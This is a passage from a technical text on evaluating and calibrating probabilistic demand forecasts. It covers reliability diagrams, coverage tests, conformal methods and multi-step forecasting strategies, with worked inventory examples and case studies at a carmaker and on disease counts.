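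### Reliability diagrams and the split of the score

A quantile reliability diagram plots each forecast against the same quantile of the demand that followed similar forecasts. If the points lie on the diagonal, planners can take the forecasts at face value. Forecasters used to group similar forecasts into bins by hand, but *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) warns that small changes to the bins can drastically alter the diagram. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) introduced an automatic grouping for yes-or-no events, and Gneiting and Resin extended it to quantiles.

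The procedure assumes that a higher forecast should never go with a lower quantile of demand. It sorts the periods by forecast and starts with each period as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher quantile than the next group up, it merges the two and recomputes the quantile. Suppose the median forecasts for five weeks were 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and demand was 26, 22, 35, 48 and 41. Demand was lower in the second week than in the first, so those weeks merge, and their lower median is 22. The last two weeks merge for the same reason, with a lower median of 41. The recalibrated forecasts are 22, 22, 35, 41 and 41, so this small sample suggests that the high forecasts were too high.

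The recalibrated values also split the average pinball loss into three parts:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that constant, and miscalibration is how much the recalibration itself improves the original forecasts. For the shop with the December peak, the expected values at the 0.9 level are:

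| Forecast | Coverage | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137.6 all year | 90% | 0 | 0 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 125.6, and 185.6 in December | 90% | 0 | 1.94 | 5.45 | 3.51 |
| 115.6, and 175.6 in December | 78% | 0.54 | 1.94 | 5.45 | 4.05 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated by this measure, and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Its zero discrimination is the only sign that it ignores the season. The seasonal forecast that is 10 units too low fails every coverage check, yet it costs the shop a quarter less than the constant one. Gneiting and Resin show that miscalibration splits into a part that adding one constant to all forecasts would remove and a part that would remain. The seasonal forecast has only the first part, so adding 10 units removes all of its miscalibration.

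The procedure fits the recalibrated values to the same outcomes it scores them on, so even a perfect forecast shows some miscalibration in a short test. Gneiting and Resin therefore add bands, computed by resampling, that show how far a calibrated forecast would deviate from the diagonal by chance.

### Tests, and how little a month can tell

Even if a 0.95 quantile forecast is perfect, there is a 24% chance (0.95²⁸) that demand never exceeds it in 28 independent days. For a 0.99 quantile, the chance is 75%. A month without a stockout is therefore weak evidence that the stock was too high.

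Paul Kupiec proposed a formal test of coverage in 1995, for banks' forecasts of their trading losses. If demand exceeded the τ quantile in x of n periods, the log-likelihood of a miss rate p is

ln L(p) = x × ln p + (n − x) × ln(1 − p),

and the test statistic is

2 × (ln L(x/n) − ln L(1 − τ)).

Kupiec's test rejects a quantile forecast at the 5% level when its statistic exceeds 3.84. For a 0.95 quantile over 28 days, the statistic is 2.87 with no misses, 3.46 with four and 6.04 with five, so the test rejects the forecast only if there are at least five misses. A forecast that really covers only 90% of days, and so lets the shop run out twice as often as planned, still passes the test 86% of the time. Estimating the coverage of a 0.95 quantile to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 independent days, or five years.

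Pooling products helps less than adding the same number of independent outcomes would, because demand for different products often moves together. Splitting the data into groups and testing each one can produce false failures. A planner who tests 100 product groups at the 5% level should expect up to five even if every forecast is right.

Kupiec's test ignores when the misses occur. In 1998, Peter Christoffersen added a test of whether a miss is more likely after another miss. Suppose the shop with the constant forecast has 37 misses in a year, 27 of them in December. Its coverage is 89.9%, so it easily passes Kupiec's test. But if a miss follows 23 of the 37 misses and only 14 of the 327 covered days, the miss rate is 62% after a miss and 4% otherwise. Christoffersen's statistic compares the likelihood of the data under these two rates with its likelihood under a single rate. Here it is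 about 75, far above the critical value, which is again 3.84.

The independence test suits forecasts made one period ahead. When forecasts are made four weeks ahead, misses cluster even if the forecasts are perfect, because the forecasts overlap. This clustering also makes Kupiec's test reject correct forecasts too often.

### Recalibration on held-out data

The most direct repair is to learn what the stated probabilities mean in practice. The forecaster fits the model on older data, forecasts a later period that the model has not seen, and computes u for each outcome. For any stated probability p, let m(p) be the share of these values that are no higher than p. The recalibrated distribution is

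new F(y) = m(F(y)).

If the stated 0.9 quantile covered 84% of held-out outcomes and the stated 0.95 quantile covered 90%, the planner uses the stated 0.95 quantile when the target is 90% coverage.

In practice the forecaster smooths the recalibration map m. Wu and Griffin describe two common choices: a two-parameter curve, which can correct bias and wrong spread, and isotonic regression, which allows any increasing curve. Because m is increasing, the recalibrated quantiles can't cross. Given enough data, the method restores average calibration over periods like the held-out ones. It can't help if the model's highest quantile is already too low, because the model has no higher quantile to use instead. It also applies the same map all year, so it can't make separate corrections for December and June.

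### Conformalised quantile regression

Conformal prediction corrects a forecast using the sizes of past errors and gives a guarantee for a limited sample. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, combined it with quantile regression. They mainly treat intervals, but also give a version that controls each end separately, which is what a stock decision needs. It has five steps:

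1. Split the past data into a training set and a calibration set of n periods.
2. Fit the quantile model on the training set and forecast the τ quantile q for each calibration period.
3. Compute each error e = y − q, which is positive when demand exceeded the forecast.
4. Sort the errors and let c be the k-th smallest, where k is τ × (n + 1) rounded up.
5. Use q + c as the quantile for new periods.

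For an interval from l to u, the error is the larger of l − y and y − u, and the correction c widens or narrows the interval equally at both ends.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration periods and the new period are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With nine calibration errors, the new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It is the largest with probability 0.1, so adding the largest of the nine past errors covers new demand with probability 90%. In general, if there are no ties,

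τ ≤ P(demand ≤ q + c) ≤ τ + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound holds for any quantile model, however bad, and for any distribution of demand, including counts. It needs at least 9 calibration periods at the 0.9 level, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. With fewer, k is larger than n and no finite correction is enough.

On simulated data whose spread varied, conformal intervals around a point forecast had an average length of 2.91 and covered 91.4% of outcomes. The intervals of Romano and colleagues had an average length of 1.99 and covered 91.1%. They were shorter because the quantile model narrows intervals where the outcome is predictable. Romano and colleagues also found that their method gave shorter intervals than competing methods across eleven public datasets, and noted that uncorrected neural-network quantiles can cover far too few outcomes. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal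 quantile regression methods*, found that the method typically gave tighter intervals than a close rival.

The coverage guarantee holds only on average across circumstances, so the method would leave the constant forecast of 137.6 units almost unchanged and December coverage at about 13%. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage is not guaranteed in any particular circumstances, but that a better original quantile model brings the method closer to the target coverage in each. If there are enough December or promotion days, the planner can also calibrate them separately, and the guarantee then holds on average within each group.

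The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration periods at the 0.9 level, the true coverage of the corrected forecast has a standard deviation of three percentage points across samples. A planner could have 86% or 94% coverage without knowing which.

*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a single stock level, the shift that brings coverage to the critical ratio minimises expected newsvendor cost of all constant shifts. A better forecast for each kind of day may still reduce that cost much further.

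### Adaptive conformal inference

Demand with a trend or a season is not exchangeable, because the order of the periods matters. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by adjusting the level after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate and a the miss rate that the method currently aims for, so that it uses the 1 − a quantile of past errors as the correction. After each period,

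new a = a + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the forecast and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers a by 0.0045, which raises the next forecast, and each covered period raises a by 0.0005. Nine covered periods cancel one miss, so the level settles only when one period in ten is a miss.

A large step size γ makes the method react quickly to change, but the forecast then jumps between too high and too low. With a very small γ, the method behaves almost as if the level were fixed. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 because it gave stable results and still adapted. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), notes that the best γ depends on how fast the ideal level changes, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance.

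The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about demand at all. After T periods, the difference between the actual miss rate and α is at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (T × γ),

where a₁ is the starting value of a. With a₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 0.50 after a year of daily forecasts, so the bound allows a miss rate of up to 60%. After five years it is 0.10. With γ = 0.05 it is 0.05 after one year, at the price of less stable forecasts.

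The guarantee is also weak because it concerns only the long-run share of misses, so the forecaster who switches between a million units and zero satisfies it too. If a falls below zero, the method's forecast is infinite, which guarantees coverage but is useless as an order. A method with a small step will also have barely adjusted by the end of a 31-day December peak.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 shares with a target coverage of 90%. They showed four shares where a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage over moving two-year windows stayed within the range expected by chance, and the adaptive version did well on all 12 shares.

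### When the miscalibration itself changes

Wu and Griffin extend adaptive conformal inference, which corrects one interval, to the whole distribution by letting the recalibration map m change over time. They designed their method for forecasts that combine several models, whose calibration can shift as the models' weights change. One version adjusts the map after each outcome, in the direction that would most have improved the latest forecast. It runs five adjustment speeds in parallel, including a speed of zero, and gives more weight to those that have worked best recently. Another version adds a small neural network that predicts the error from the shape of the current forecast, such as its width and skew, before the outcome is known.

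The simulations covered seven kinds of miscalibration over 2,001 periods, with ten repetitions each. In six of them, the adaptive map, which learns only from past outcomes, had a worse log score than a single fixed map re-estimated from all past data. Where the miscalibration was constant, the fixed map grew more precise with time, while the adaptive map kept fluctuating around the right correction. The exception was a forecast that switched between too narrow and too wide. The two errors nearly cancelled in the pooled histogram, so the fixed map made almost no correction, and the adaptive map beat it in every repetition. The network reacted fastest: when the forecasts became too wide, its gain appeared in the first period, while the other methods gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods.

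The combined forecasts were already close to calibrated on monthly returns of nine currencies from 1990 to 2020. No recalibration method improved their log score significantly, and some made it significantly worse. On quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014, the original forecasts failed three tests of uniformity, while the forecasts from all six recalibration methods passed them. The best adaptive method improved the score of the 95% intervals by about 9%, but the fixed map with two parameters had the best log score. A fixed map with 13 parameters, which Wu and Griffin fitted to at most 150 observations, scored worse than no recalibration, though not significantly.

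Adaptive maps can also make successive errors depend on each other. In one simulated case, the fixed maps passed a test of independence in about 7 of 12 settings, while the adaptive two-parameter maps passed in none. Wu and Griffin did not test demand data, but a planner with two or three years of weekly history is in much the same position as the inflation forecaster. This favours a simple fixed map unless there is clear evidence that the miscalibration has changed.

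### Stock levels that depend on each other

Conformal methods calibrate one decision at a time, but a supply chain has several stock levels that must work together. Yang and colleagues study a chain in which a factory supplies a warehouse, which supplies a shop. Each stage's stock level must cover demand over a longer period than the one before it, and a customer is served on time only if every level is high enough.

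The cheapest policy gives each stage a target for the probability that stock is sufficient there and at every stage closer to the customer. With extra holding costs of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 per unit at the three stages, counting from the customer, and a penalty of 9 per unit of delayed demand, the targets are 90.9%, 86.4% and 81.8%. The second stage's stock level is therefore a quantile of demand in only those planning cycles where the first stage's level was sufficient, and it must be sufficient in 95% of those cycles to reach 86.4% overall.

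The past cycles in the calibration data that set the first level also determine which cycles count as successes, and the model for the second level may have been trained on them. A new cycle played no part in either step, so it is no longer exchangeable with the past ones. Yang and colleagues solve this by splitting the calibration data into separate parts, one for each stage. They prove that all stages then succeed together with at least the target probability, whatever the quality of the forecasts, provided that planning cycles are independent and come from the same distribution.

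The simulation used three stages, 1,000 training cycles and 1,000 calibration cycles, with a demand model that deliberately had the wrong form. Averaged over 100 runs, all three levels were sufficient in 81.98% of cycles, against a target of 81.82%. The cost was 5.5% lower than with the standard safe approach, which calibrates each level separately and adds up the allowed failure rates. The standard approach stocks too much because it counts a cycle twice when two levels fail. Conformal calibration that ignored the link between the stages fell 4.7 percentage points short of the final target.

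They also built a test from 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals, grouped into four-hour cycles and treated as demand on a hypothetical three-stage chain. Uncorrected quantiles from gradient boosting were sufficient at all three stages in only 46% of the later test cycles. Calibration raised this to 80.5%, just under the target of 81.8%, and cut the cost by 22%. The remaining shortfall is consistent with a change in demand between the calibration and test periods, which the guarantee does not allow for. Adding up the allowed failure rates was slightly cheaper than the new method for the gradient boosting forecasts and slightly more expensive for linear quantile regression.

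When there are many stages, splitting the data can leave a stage with too few calibration cycles to set a finite stock level. With ten stages and 300 calibration cycles, this happened to at least one stage in 33 of 50 runs. Reusing the calibration data is also valid if the forecasting model stays fixed, and in a separate comparison, a valid form of reuse cost less than fresh data in all six settings. The theory treats each planning cycle as a separate draw, so it does not cover a chain whose leftover stock and backlogs carry over from one cycle to the next.

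## Forecasting several periods ahead: direct, recursive and averaged strategies

Because of lead times, planners often need forecasts well beyond the next period. Forecasters can produce these in several ways, and the choice matters more for quantiles than for means because every unknown period in between adds uncertainty.

### Recursive, direct and hybrid strategies

Suppose a forecaster at the end of week t uses the last d weeks of demand, from y_t back to y_(t−d+1), as inputs. The recursive strategy trains one model f to forecast the next week and applies it repeatedly. The forecast for next week is

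ŷ_(t+1) = f(y_t, y_(t−1), …, y_(t−d+1)).

For the week after, the forecaster puts that forecast in the place of the missing observation and drops the oldest week:

ŷ_(t+2) = f(ŷ_(t+1), y_t, …, y_(t−d+2)).

Beyond d weeks ahead, every input is itself a forecast.

The direct strategy trains a separate model for each horizon h, and each one uses only observed demand:

ŷ_(t+h) = f_h(y_t, …, y_(t−d+1)).

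The hybrid strategy, often called DirRec, also has a model for each horizon, but adds the weeks in between to its inputs:

ŷ_(t+h) = f_h(ŷ_(t+h−1), …, ŷ_(t+1), y_t, …, y_(t−d+1)).

In training, the weeks between the forecast date and the target week are in the past, so the model learns from their actual demand. At the forecast date, the forecaster has to use forecasts for those weeks instead.

*A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) also describes models that forecast several horizons at once, as Amazon's MQ-RNN does. A compromise is to split the horizon into blocks, for example twelve weeks into three blocks of four, and train one multi-output model for each block.

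### Efficiency against accumulated error

If the one-step model has the right form, the recursive strategy uses the data best. Suppose demand is an autoregression, in which each week's deviation from the mean is 0.8 times the previous week's plus a random shock. The best forecast of the deviation four weeks ahead is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, times this week's deviation. A recursive forecaster estimates the 0.8 and raises it to the fourth power, while a direct forecaster estimates the 0.41 from pairs of weeks four weeks apart. In a long series, the direct forecaster needs about 1.6 times as many observations for the same precision.

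A recursive forecast carries forward the errors of a one-step model that has the wrong form. Suppose customers restock every other week, so each week's deviation from mean demand is 0.6 times the deviation two weeks earlier plus a shock. Demand in neighbouring weeks is then uncorrelated. A one-step model whose only input is last week's demand detects no pattern, so its recursive forecast is the mean at every horizon. A direct two-week model with the same single input estimates the 0.6 coefficient. After a week 50 units above the mean, it correctly forecasts 30 units above the mean two weeks later.

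Small errors in the coefficients can also grow. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, writes the error of an autoregressive forecast h steps ahead as

φ^h × y − (φ + δ)^h × y,

where φ is the true coefficient, δ the error in its estimate and y the latest deviation from the mean. With φ = 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 and a latest week 100 units above the mean, the forecast is 10 units too high one week ahead and 25 units too high four weeks ahead. Moreira describes the growth as exponential, but that is true only if the estimated coefficient exceeds 1. Here the error peaks at 27 units after six or seven weeks and then shrinks, because both forecasts return to the mean.

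Finer time periods mean more recursive steps for the same planning horizon. Moreira forecast a year of Portuguese public contracts for IT services from data at six levels of detail, from annual to daily. With daily data, which needed 365 steps, the Holt–Winters method, a seasonal form of exponential smoothing, missed the yearly total by 426%. Linear regression missed it by 16% to 17% at every level of detail. A recurrent neural network did best with daily data, missing the total by 4%, so more steps do not always mean a worse forecast. The study covers only one series, and the neural network's result comes from one random starting point.

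Direct forecasts avoid accumulated error, but nothing links one horizon to the next. Ben Taieb and colleagues point out that separate models can turn a smooth trend into a broken curve, such as forecasts of 100, 108, 103 and 115 for a steadily growing product. A factory planning production from these forecasts would change its schedule unnecessarily. Separate quantiles for weeks four and five also don't show whether high demand in one week tends to come with high demand in the other, which a planner needs to know to forecast a total over several weeks. Direct forecasting also takes more computing, since six horizons and nine quantile levels need 54 direct models but only nine recursive ones.

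Comparisons of the strategies have given contradictory results. Ben Taieb and colleagues cite two studies that favoured recursive forecasts over direct ones and four that favoured direct ones. The hybrid beat both on two series, and multi-output models did worse than recursive and direct forecasts in two studies but better in two others. When Ben Taieb and colleagues ran their own test on 111 daily series of cash withdrawals, multi-output models were the most accurate. That test used a single learning algorithm and point forecasts, so it does not show which strategy gives the best quantiles.

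### Why a quantile cannot be fed back

A recursive point forecast uses the expected demand for week one in place of the unknown actual demand. This method doesn't work for quantiles, because even a perfect one-step model for the 0.9 quantile gives the wrong answer for later weeks if its output is repeatedly fed back in as the previous week's demand.

Take the autoregression with coefficient 0.8 again, let the shocks be normal with a standard deviation of 10, and start at the mean. The 0.9 quantile one week ahead is 12.8 units above the mean. Four weeks ahead, demand has been through four shocks, and the earlier ones have partly faded, so its standard deviation is

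10 × √(1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁶) = 15.2.

The true 0.9 quantile for week four is 1.28 standard deviations, or 19.5, above the mean. Feeding each week's 0.9 quantile into the next week's forecast gives values above the mean of 12.8 in week one, 0.8 × 12.8 + 12.8 = 23.1 in week two, 31.3 in week three and 37.8 in week four. Demand in week four stays below this last value with probability 99.4%, instead of the intended 90%, because the calculation assumes demand reaches its 0.9 quantile in each of the first three weeks, which is very unlikely.

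Feeding back the median instead makes the forecast too low. The median stays at the mean every week, so the four-week 0.9 quantile is again 12.8, which covers demand only 80% of the time. This version includes the uncertainty of the last week but treats demand in the three weeks before it as known.

| Weeks ahead | True 0.9 quantile | 0.9 quantiles fed back | Coverage | Medians fed back | Coverage |
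|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 90% | 12.8 | 90% |
| 2 | 16.4 | 23.1 | 96% | 12.8 | 84% |
| 4 | 19.5 | 37.8 | 99.4% | 12.8 | 80% |
| 8 | 21.1 | 53.3 | 99.9% | 12.8 | 78% |

If a planner sets stock for week four alone, with each unit short costing 9 and each unit left over costing 1, feeding back the 0.9 quantiles raises the expected cost to 43% above the minimum, and feeding back medians raises it to 11% above.

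The hybrid strategy has the same weakness. Its four-week model learns from the actual demand of week three, so for this series it learns the one-step relationship, 0.8 times last week plus 12.8. A direct model avoids this problem because the demand it learns from already contains the effect of all four shocks. Trained with the pinball loss on pairs of weeks four weeks apart, it learns 0.41 times today's deviation plus 19.5.

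In *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026) use a method similar to the shortcut. They estimate separate coefficients for the quantile levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For each level, they simulate the model forward with normally distributed shocks and report the median of the simulated values as the quantile forecast. Because the shocks are symmetric, they don't change the median in a linear model. For the demand series above, this method would also give 37.8 four weeks ahead.

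In every comparison they report, their forecasts for the 0.9 quantile had a pinball loss 4% to 65% higher than that of a standard model with changing volatility. Feeding back quantiles can't be the only reason, since the loss was also 25% to 53% higher one month ahead, where nothing is fed back. The researchers suggest that sudden price rises come from supply disruptions that are hard to foresee. They also forecast growth rates, which tend to be less persistent than price levels, and the shortcut causes less error when persistence is low. With a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.8, it gives 16.0 four steps ahead, compared with a true value of 13.1.

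### Simulating sample paths

The correct recursion feeds back random draws from the forecast distribution, not quantiles. Each run produces a sample path, one possible future for all the periods up to the horizon. The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Forecast the whole distribution of next week's demand.
2. Draw one value from it at random.
3. Add that value to the history as if it had happened, and update all inputs that depend on it, such as the average of the last four weeks.
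4. Repeat until the horizon.
5. Start again from today's data and repeat the whole process, for example 1,000 times.
6. For each week, sort the simulated values and read off the quantiles.

A forecaster can draw a value from a quantile model by picking a random level between 0 and 1 and taking the model's quantile at that level. In the example, levels of 0.73, 0.38, 0.88 and 0.54 correspond to shocks of 6.1, −3.1, 11.7 and 1.0, which produce a path of 6.1, 1.8, 13.2 and 11.6 units above the mean. Across many paths, 90% of the values for week four lie below 19.5. Unlike either shortcut, this method produces high and low weeks in the right proportions.

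This method needs the complete one-step distribution. A model whose highest output is the 0.9 quantile gives no value for the tenth of draws above that level. Every other input to the model needs a future value too. Planned prices and promotions are usually known, but the forecaster must simulate the weather or the sales of related products, or leave them out.

Random draws add noise to the forecast. In the example, the simulated 0.9 quantile for week four has a standard error of about 0.8 units with 1,000 paths and 2.6 units with 100. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, reduces this noise by simulating each path only up to the week before the final one. For each path, the model then gives an exact distribution for the final week, and the forecast is the average of these distributions.

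Simulation doesn't correct errors in the one-step model. If the model estimates the shocks' standard deviation as 8 instead of 10, every upper quantile will be 20% too close to the mean at every horizon. The model may also produce unrealistic forecasts when a simulated path reaches demand levels that never occurred in the training data.

### Averaging direct and recursive forecasts

Recursive and direct forecasts tend to have different errors, so averaging them can cancel some of the error. YeonJun In and Jae-Yoon Jung averaged the two in DRFAM-PP (direct recursive forecast averaging via partial pooling), which won M5 Accuracy, the point-forecast part of the M5 competition. Partial pooling means training each model on a group of related series, rather than training one model per series or a single model for all of them.

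In *Automobile demand forecasting*, Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025) extended the method from point forecasts to quantiles at a German premium carmaker. Their data contain about 190,000 monthly order counts for one brand over twelve years. The finest level has 4,386 series, each for one combination of market and product type, from 23 markets and 501 product types. Of these series, 79% have frequent orders of very uneven size. The series add up to product lines, product clusters, markets and the whole brand.

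The researchers forecast six months ahead, in line with the company's planning cycle, at the same nine quantile levels as M5. They retrained the models each month and tested them on seven overlapping six-month windows in the final year. The models were LightGBM boosted trees, with separate training for each quantile level. They compared two kinds of average, both of which average the forecast values at the same quantile level:

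- The plain average combines the direct, recursive and hybrid forecasts with equal weights.
- The pooled average uses only direct and recursive forecasts, but takes them from models trained on several different groups of series.

In the pooled average, a car sold in Italy might get direct and recursive forecasts from a model for its body type, a model for Italy and a model for a cluster of similar markets. Its forecast is the average of these six. In one version, the groups follow the company's hierarchy of markets and products. In the other, an optimisation selects them from ten candidate groupings by minimising

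the total validation loss of all series + λ × the total cost of the groupings used,

where a grouping costs more if it needs more models or if its groups differ greatly in size. The researchers chose λ at the point where additional groupings stopped bringing much improvement. They then kept the three most useful groupings: body type, market and market cluster. With 8 body types, 23 markets and 5 clusters, there are 36 groups. Six direct models and one recursive model for each group and quantile level make 2,268 models for every forecast date.

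At long horizons, it is hard to justify anything more elaborate than equal weights. Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, combined dozens of models on 3,568 series, including electricity use, road traffic and taxi rides. Weights that changed with each model's recent accuracy worked best for short horizons. As the horizon grew, most of these schemes had little or no advantage over a simple average. One likely reason is that the accuracy of a six-month forecast can't be measured until six months later, so the weights are always based on old evidence. Cerqueira and Torgo tested only point forecasts.

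### Results at the carmaker

The table shows the scaled pinball loss, averaged over the nine quantile levels. Lower is better. The "best statistical" column gives the lowest loss among several standard methods, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, at each level.

| Level | Series | Best statistical | Direct | Recursive | Hybrid | Plain average | Pooled average, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
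| Brand | 1 | 0.334 | 0.320 | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.240 | – |
| Market | 23 | 0.362 | 0.249 | 0.202 | 0.217 | 0.206 | – |
| Market and product cluster | 115 | 0.390 | 0.229 | 0.206 | 0.257 | 0.200 | – |
| Market and product line | 412 | 0.362 | 0.185 | 0.155 | 0.206 | 0.145 | – |
| Market and product type | 4,386 | 0.310 | 0.227 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.181 | 0.128 |

At the finest level, the optimised pooled average had a loss 17% lower than the hybrid strategy, which was the best single one, and 25% lower than the recursive strategy. Pools that followed the company's hierarchy did nearly as well, with a loss of 0.134. The researchers did not apply the pooled average at higher levels because there were too few series.

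The plain average was best only at the two middle product levels, cluster and line. For the brand and for whole markets, recursive forecasts alone were slightly better, although Nahrendorf and colleagues state in their summary that the plain average was also the most accurate for markets. At the finest level, the plain average was worse than both the recursive and the hybrid forecasts. Its loss there was 0.181, compared with a mean of 0.184 for its three members, so the members' errors hardly cancelled. At the product-line level, averaging reduced the loss from a mean of 0.182 to 0.145.

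Pooling may therefore explain more of the gain at the finest level than the mix of direct and recursive forecasts. The pooled average differs from the plain average in that it trains on groups of series and leaves out the hybrid. The study does not test pooled direct or pooled recursive forecasts on their own, which would separate the effect of pooling from that of mixing.

The gap to the statistical methods is also hard to interpret. Nahrendorf and colleagues say they trained all models separately for each quantile level, but it is not clear what this means for methods such as the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value. At the finest level, ARIMA had a smaller scaled squared error than the direct and recursive models (0.539 against 0.581 and 0.576), but a much larger pinball loss.

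Nahrendorf and colleagues' recursive formula feeds each model's own forecasts back as inputs. With a separate model for each quantile level, the 0.9 model uses its own 0.9 quantile for month one as that month's demand. This is the shortcut that gave 37.8 instead of 19.5 in the earlier example. Averaging doesn't remove the error, because the average of a correct direct forecast and the fed-back forecast in that example is 28.7, which covers demand 97% of the time instead of 90%. The researchers also modelled the monthly changes of each series. If a forecast for month six adds up six monthly 0.9 quantiles and the changes are independent, it lies about 2.4 times as far above today's level as it should.

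The recursive forecasts still had a lower average loss than the direct ones at every level. The loss is averaged over nine quantile levels and depends mostly on the centre of the distribution, where feeding back a median does little harm, so the tails could be far too wide without affecting it much. Coverage by horizon would show whether they were, but the study reports no coverage.

Two other choices make the upper quantiles less trustworthy. The researchers tuned the trees on squared error and selected the groupings on a scaled version of it, which favors settings that suit the mean and may not suit the tails. The tuned trees could also have leaves with as few as 14 observations, far too few to estimate a 0.995 quantile. At the finest level, naive forecasts and ARIMA were slightly better than the pooled average at the 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles, which Nahrendorf and colleagues attribute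 to the simple methods' tendency to forecast too high.

The pooled average, by contrast, tends to forecast too low. On the study's measure of bias, its point forecasts fell short of demand by 50% at the finest level, compared with 3% for the plain average. This matters little for the lower and middle quantiles, where the method did best, but a great deal to a planner who uses the upper quantiles to set stocks of parts.

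The pooled average had the smallest squared error in 65% of markets, mostly stable ones with high sales, while models trained on all series together were still more accurate in small or fast-changing markets. Statistical tests favoured the optimised pooled average over the alternatives, but the seven test windows share most of their months and come from a single year, so an unusual year for the car market would affect all of them.

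### Recursive simulation of sparse counts

Huang studied recursive forecasting in which the forecaster feeds simulated values back into the model. The data are weekly case counts of four infectious diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures from 1999 to 2024. They resemble sales of slow-moving products because, in the sparsest series, 78% of the weekly counts are zero, and the variance exceeds the mean. A neural network uses recent counts from the prefecture, its neighbours and the whole country to predict the mean and dispersion of a negative binomial distribution for next week. Forecasts for two to four weeks ahead come from 1,000 sample paths.

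Huang proves an upper limit on the error of such forecasts that grows with the square root of the horizon. An older argument adds up the errors of the individual steps, which gives a limit that grows in proportion to the horizon. The error here is the total variation distance between the forecast distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the distance is 0.05, an interval that the model expects to cover 90% of outcomes covers at least 85%.

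The proof uses a second measure of the difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds exactly across steps. The total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence. If each step adds a divergence of 0.005, the limit on the distance is √0.0025 = 0.05 after one step and √0.01 = 0.10 after four. Adding the one-step limits instead would give 0.20 after four steps. After 16 steps, the limit is 0.20 using the divergence and 0.80 using the sum.

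The result requires the negative binomial model to be correct and the prefectures to be independent of each other, given the past. It bounds the error for all 47 prefectures together, so the bound is very loose for any one of them. It does not cover feeding quantiles back into the model.

In a simulation where the model was correct, Huang found that the stated and true coverage of 90% intervals four steps ahead differed by an average of 3.7 percentage points with 250 observations and 0.4 points with 16,000. Five years of weekly sales for one product give about 260 observations, so a planner would need to train on many products together to get the smaller gap.

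Huang also built a direct version of the model, in which one network outputs a separate distribution for each of the four horizons. On the syphilis data, its weighted interval score was 0.521, compared with 0.518 for recursive simulation and 0.519 for an average of the two forecasts. Recursive simulation scored better at every horizon, but the differences are below 1% and come from one disease, which Huang used to develop the model.

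The direct version was already less accurate one week ahead, at 0.515 against 0.510 for the recursive version, even though error cannot accumulate over a single step. It may have lost accuracy because one network had to forecast all four horizons. The gap one week ahead was larger than its average over the four weeks, so the recursive version's advantage must have been smaller, on average, at the longer horizons.

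Huang also compared the final recursive model with the averaged quantiles of three Temporal Fusion Transformers, neural networks that forecast all horizons directly. The recursive model scored 0.6% to 1.0% better on each of the four diseases, but the difference was statistically significant only for amebiasis, the one disease that Huang had set aside for the final test. The recursive model's lead was smaller four weeks ahead than one week ahead for all four diseases. It fell from 0.0016 to 0.0011 for amebiasis and from 0.0081 to 0.0035 for a type of *E. coli* infection. The two methods also differ in their inputs and training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the forecasting strategy.

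These results weaken the standard objection to recursive forecasting, at least for horizons up to four weeks. The carmaker forecast six months ahead, through model launches and facelifts that a one-step model may not capture. There the pooled average beat each individual strategy at the finest level, but recursive forecasts alone were best for the brand and for whole markets. Huang's average of direct and recursive forecasts did not beat recursive forecasts alone. Neither study tested properly simulated recursive forecasts over a long horizon, so it is unclear how far ahead such forecasts keep their advantage.

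Shocks that hit many series at once also make simulation harder. Huang draws each prefecture's count independently, although reporting falls everywhere during public holidays. The independent draws do not affect a single prefecture's forecast one week ahead, but they do from the second week on, because the model then uses the simulated counts of neighbouring prefectures as inputs, and real counts rise and fall together more than simulated ones.

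## From single periods to totals over a lead time or a product group

A planner who waits a week for each delivery needs enough stock for the whole week's demand. Most methods described so far forecast each day or week separately, and adding up the daily quantiles does not give the quantile of the week's total demand. The same problem arises when adding up demand across many stores supplied by one warehouse.

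### Marginal and joint distributions

The marginal distribution of Tuesday's demand gives the probability of each level of demand that day, regardless of demand on the other days. The joint distribution of the week gives the probability of every combination of seven daily demands. The marginals can be derived from the joint distribution, but they do not determine it.

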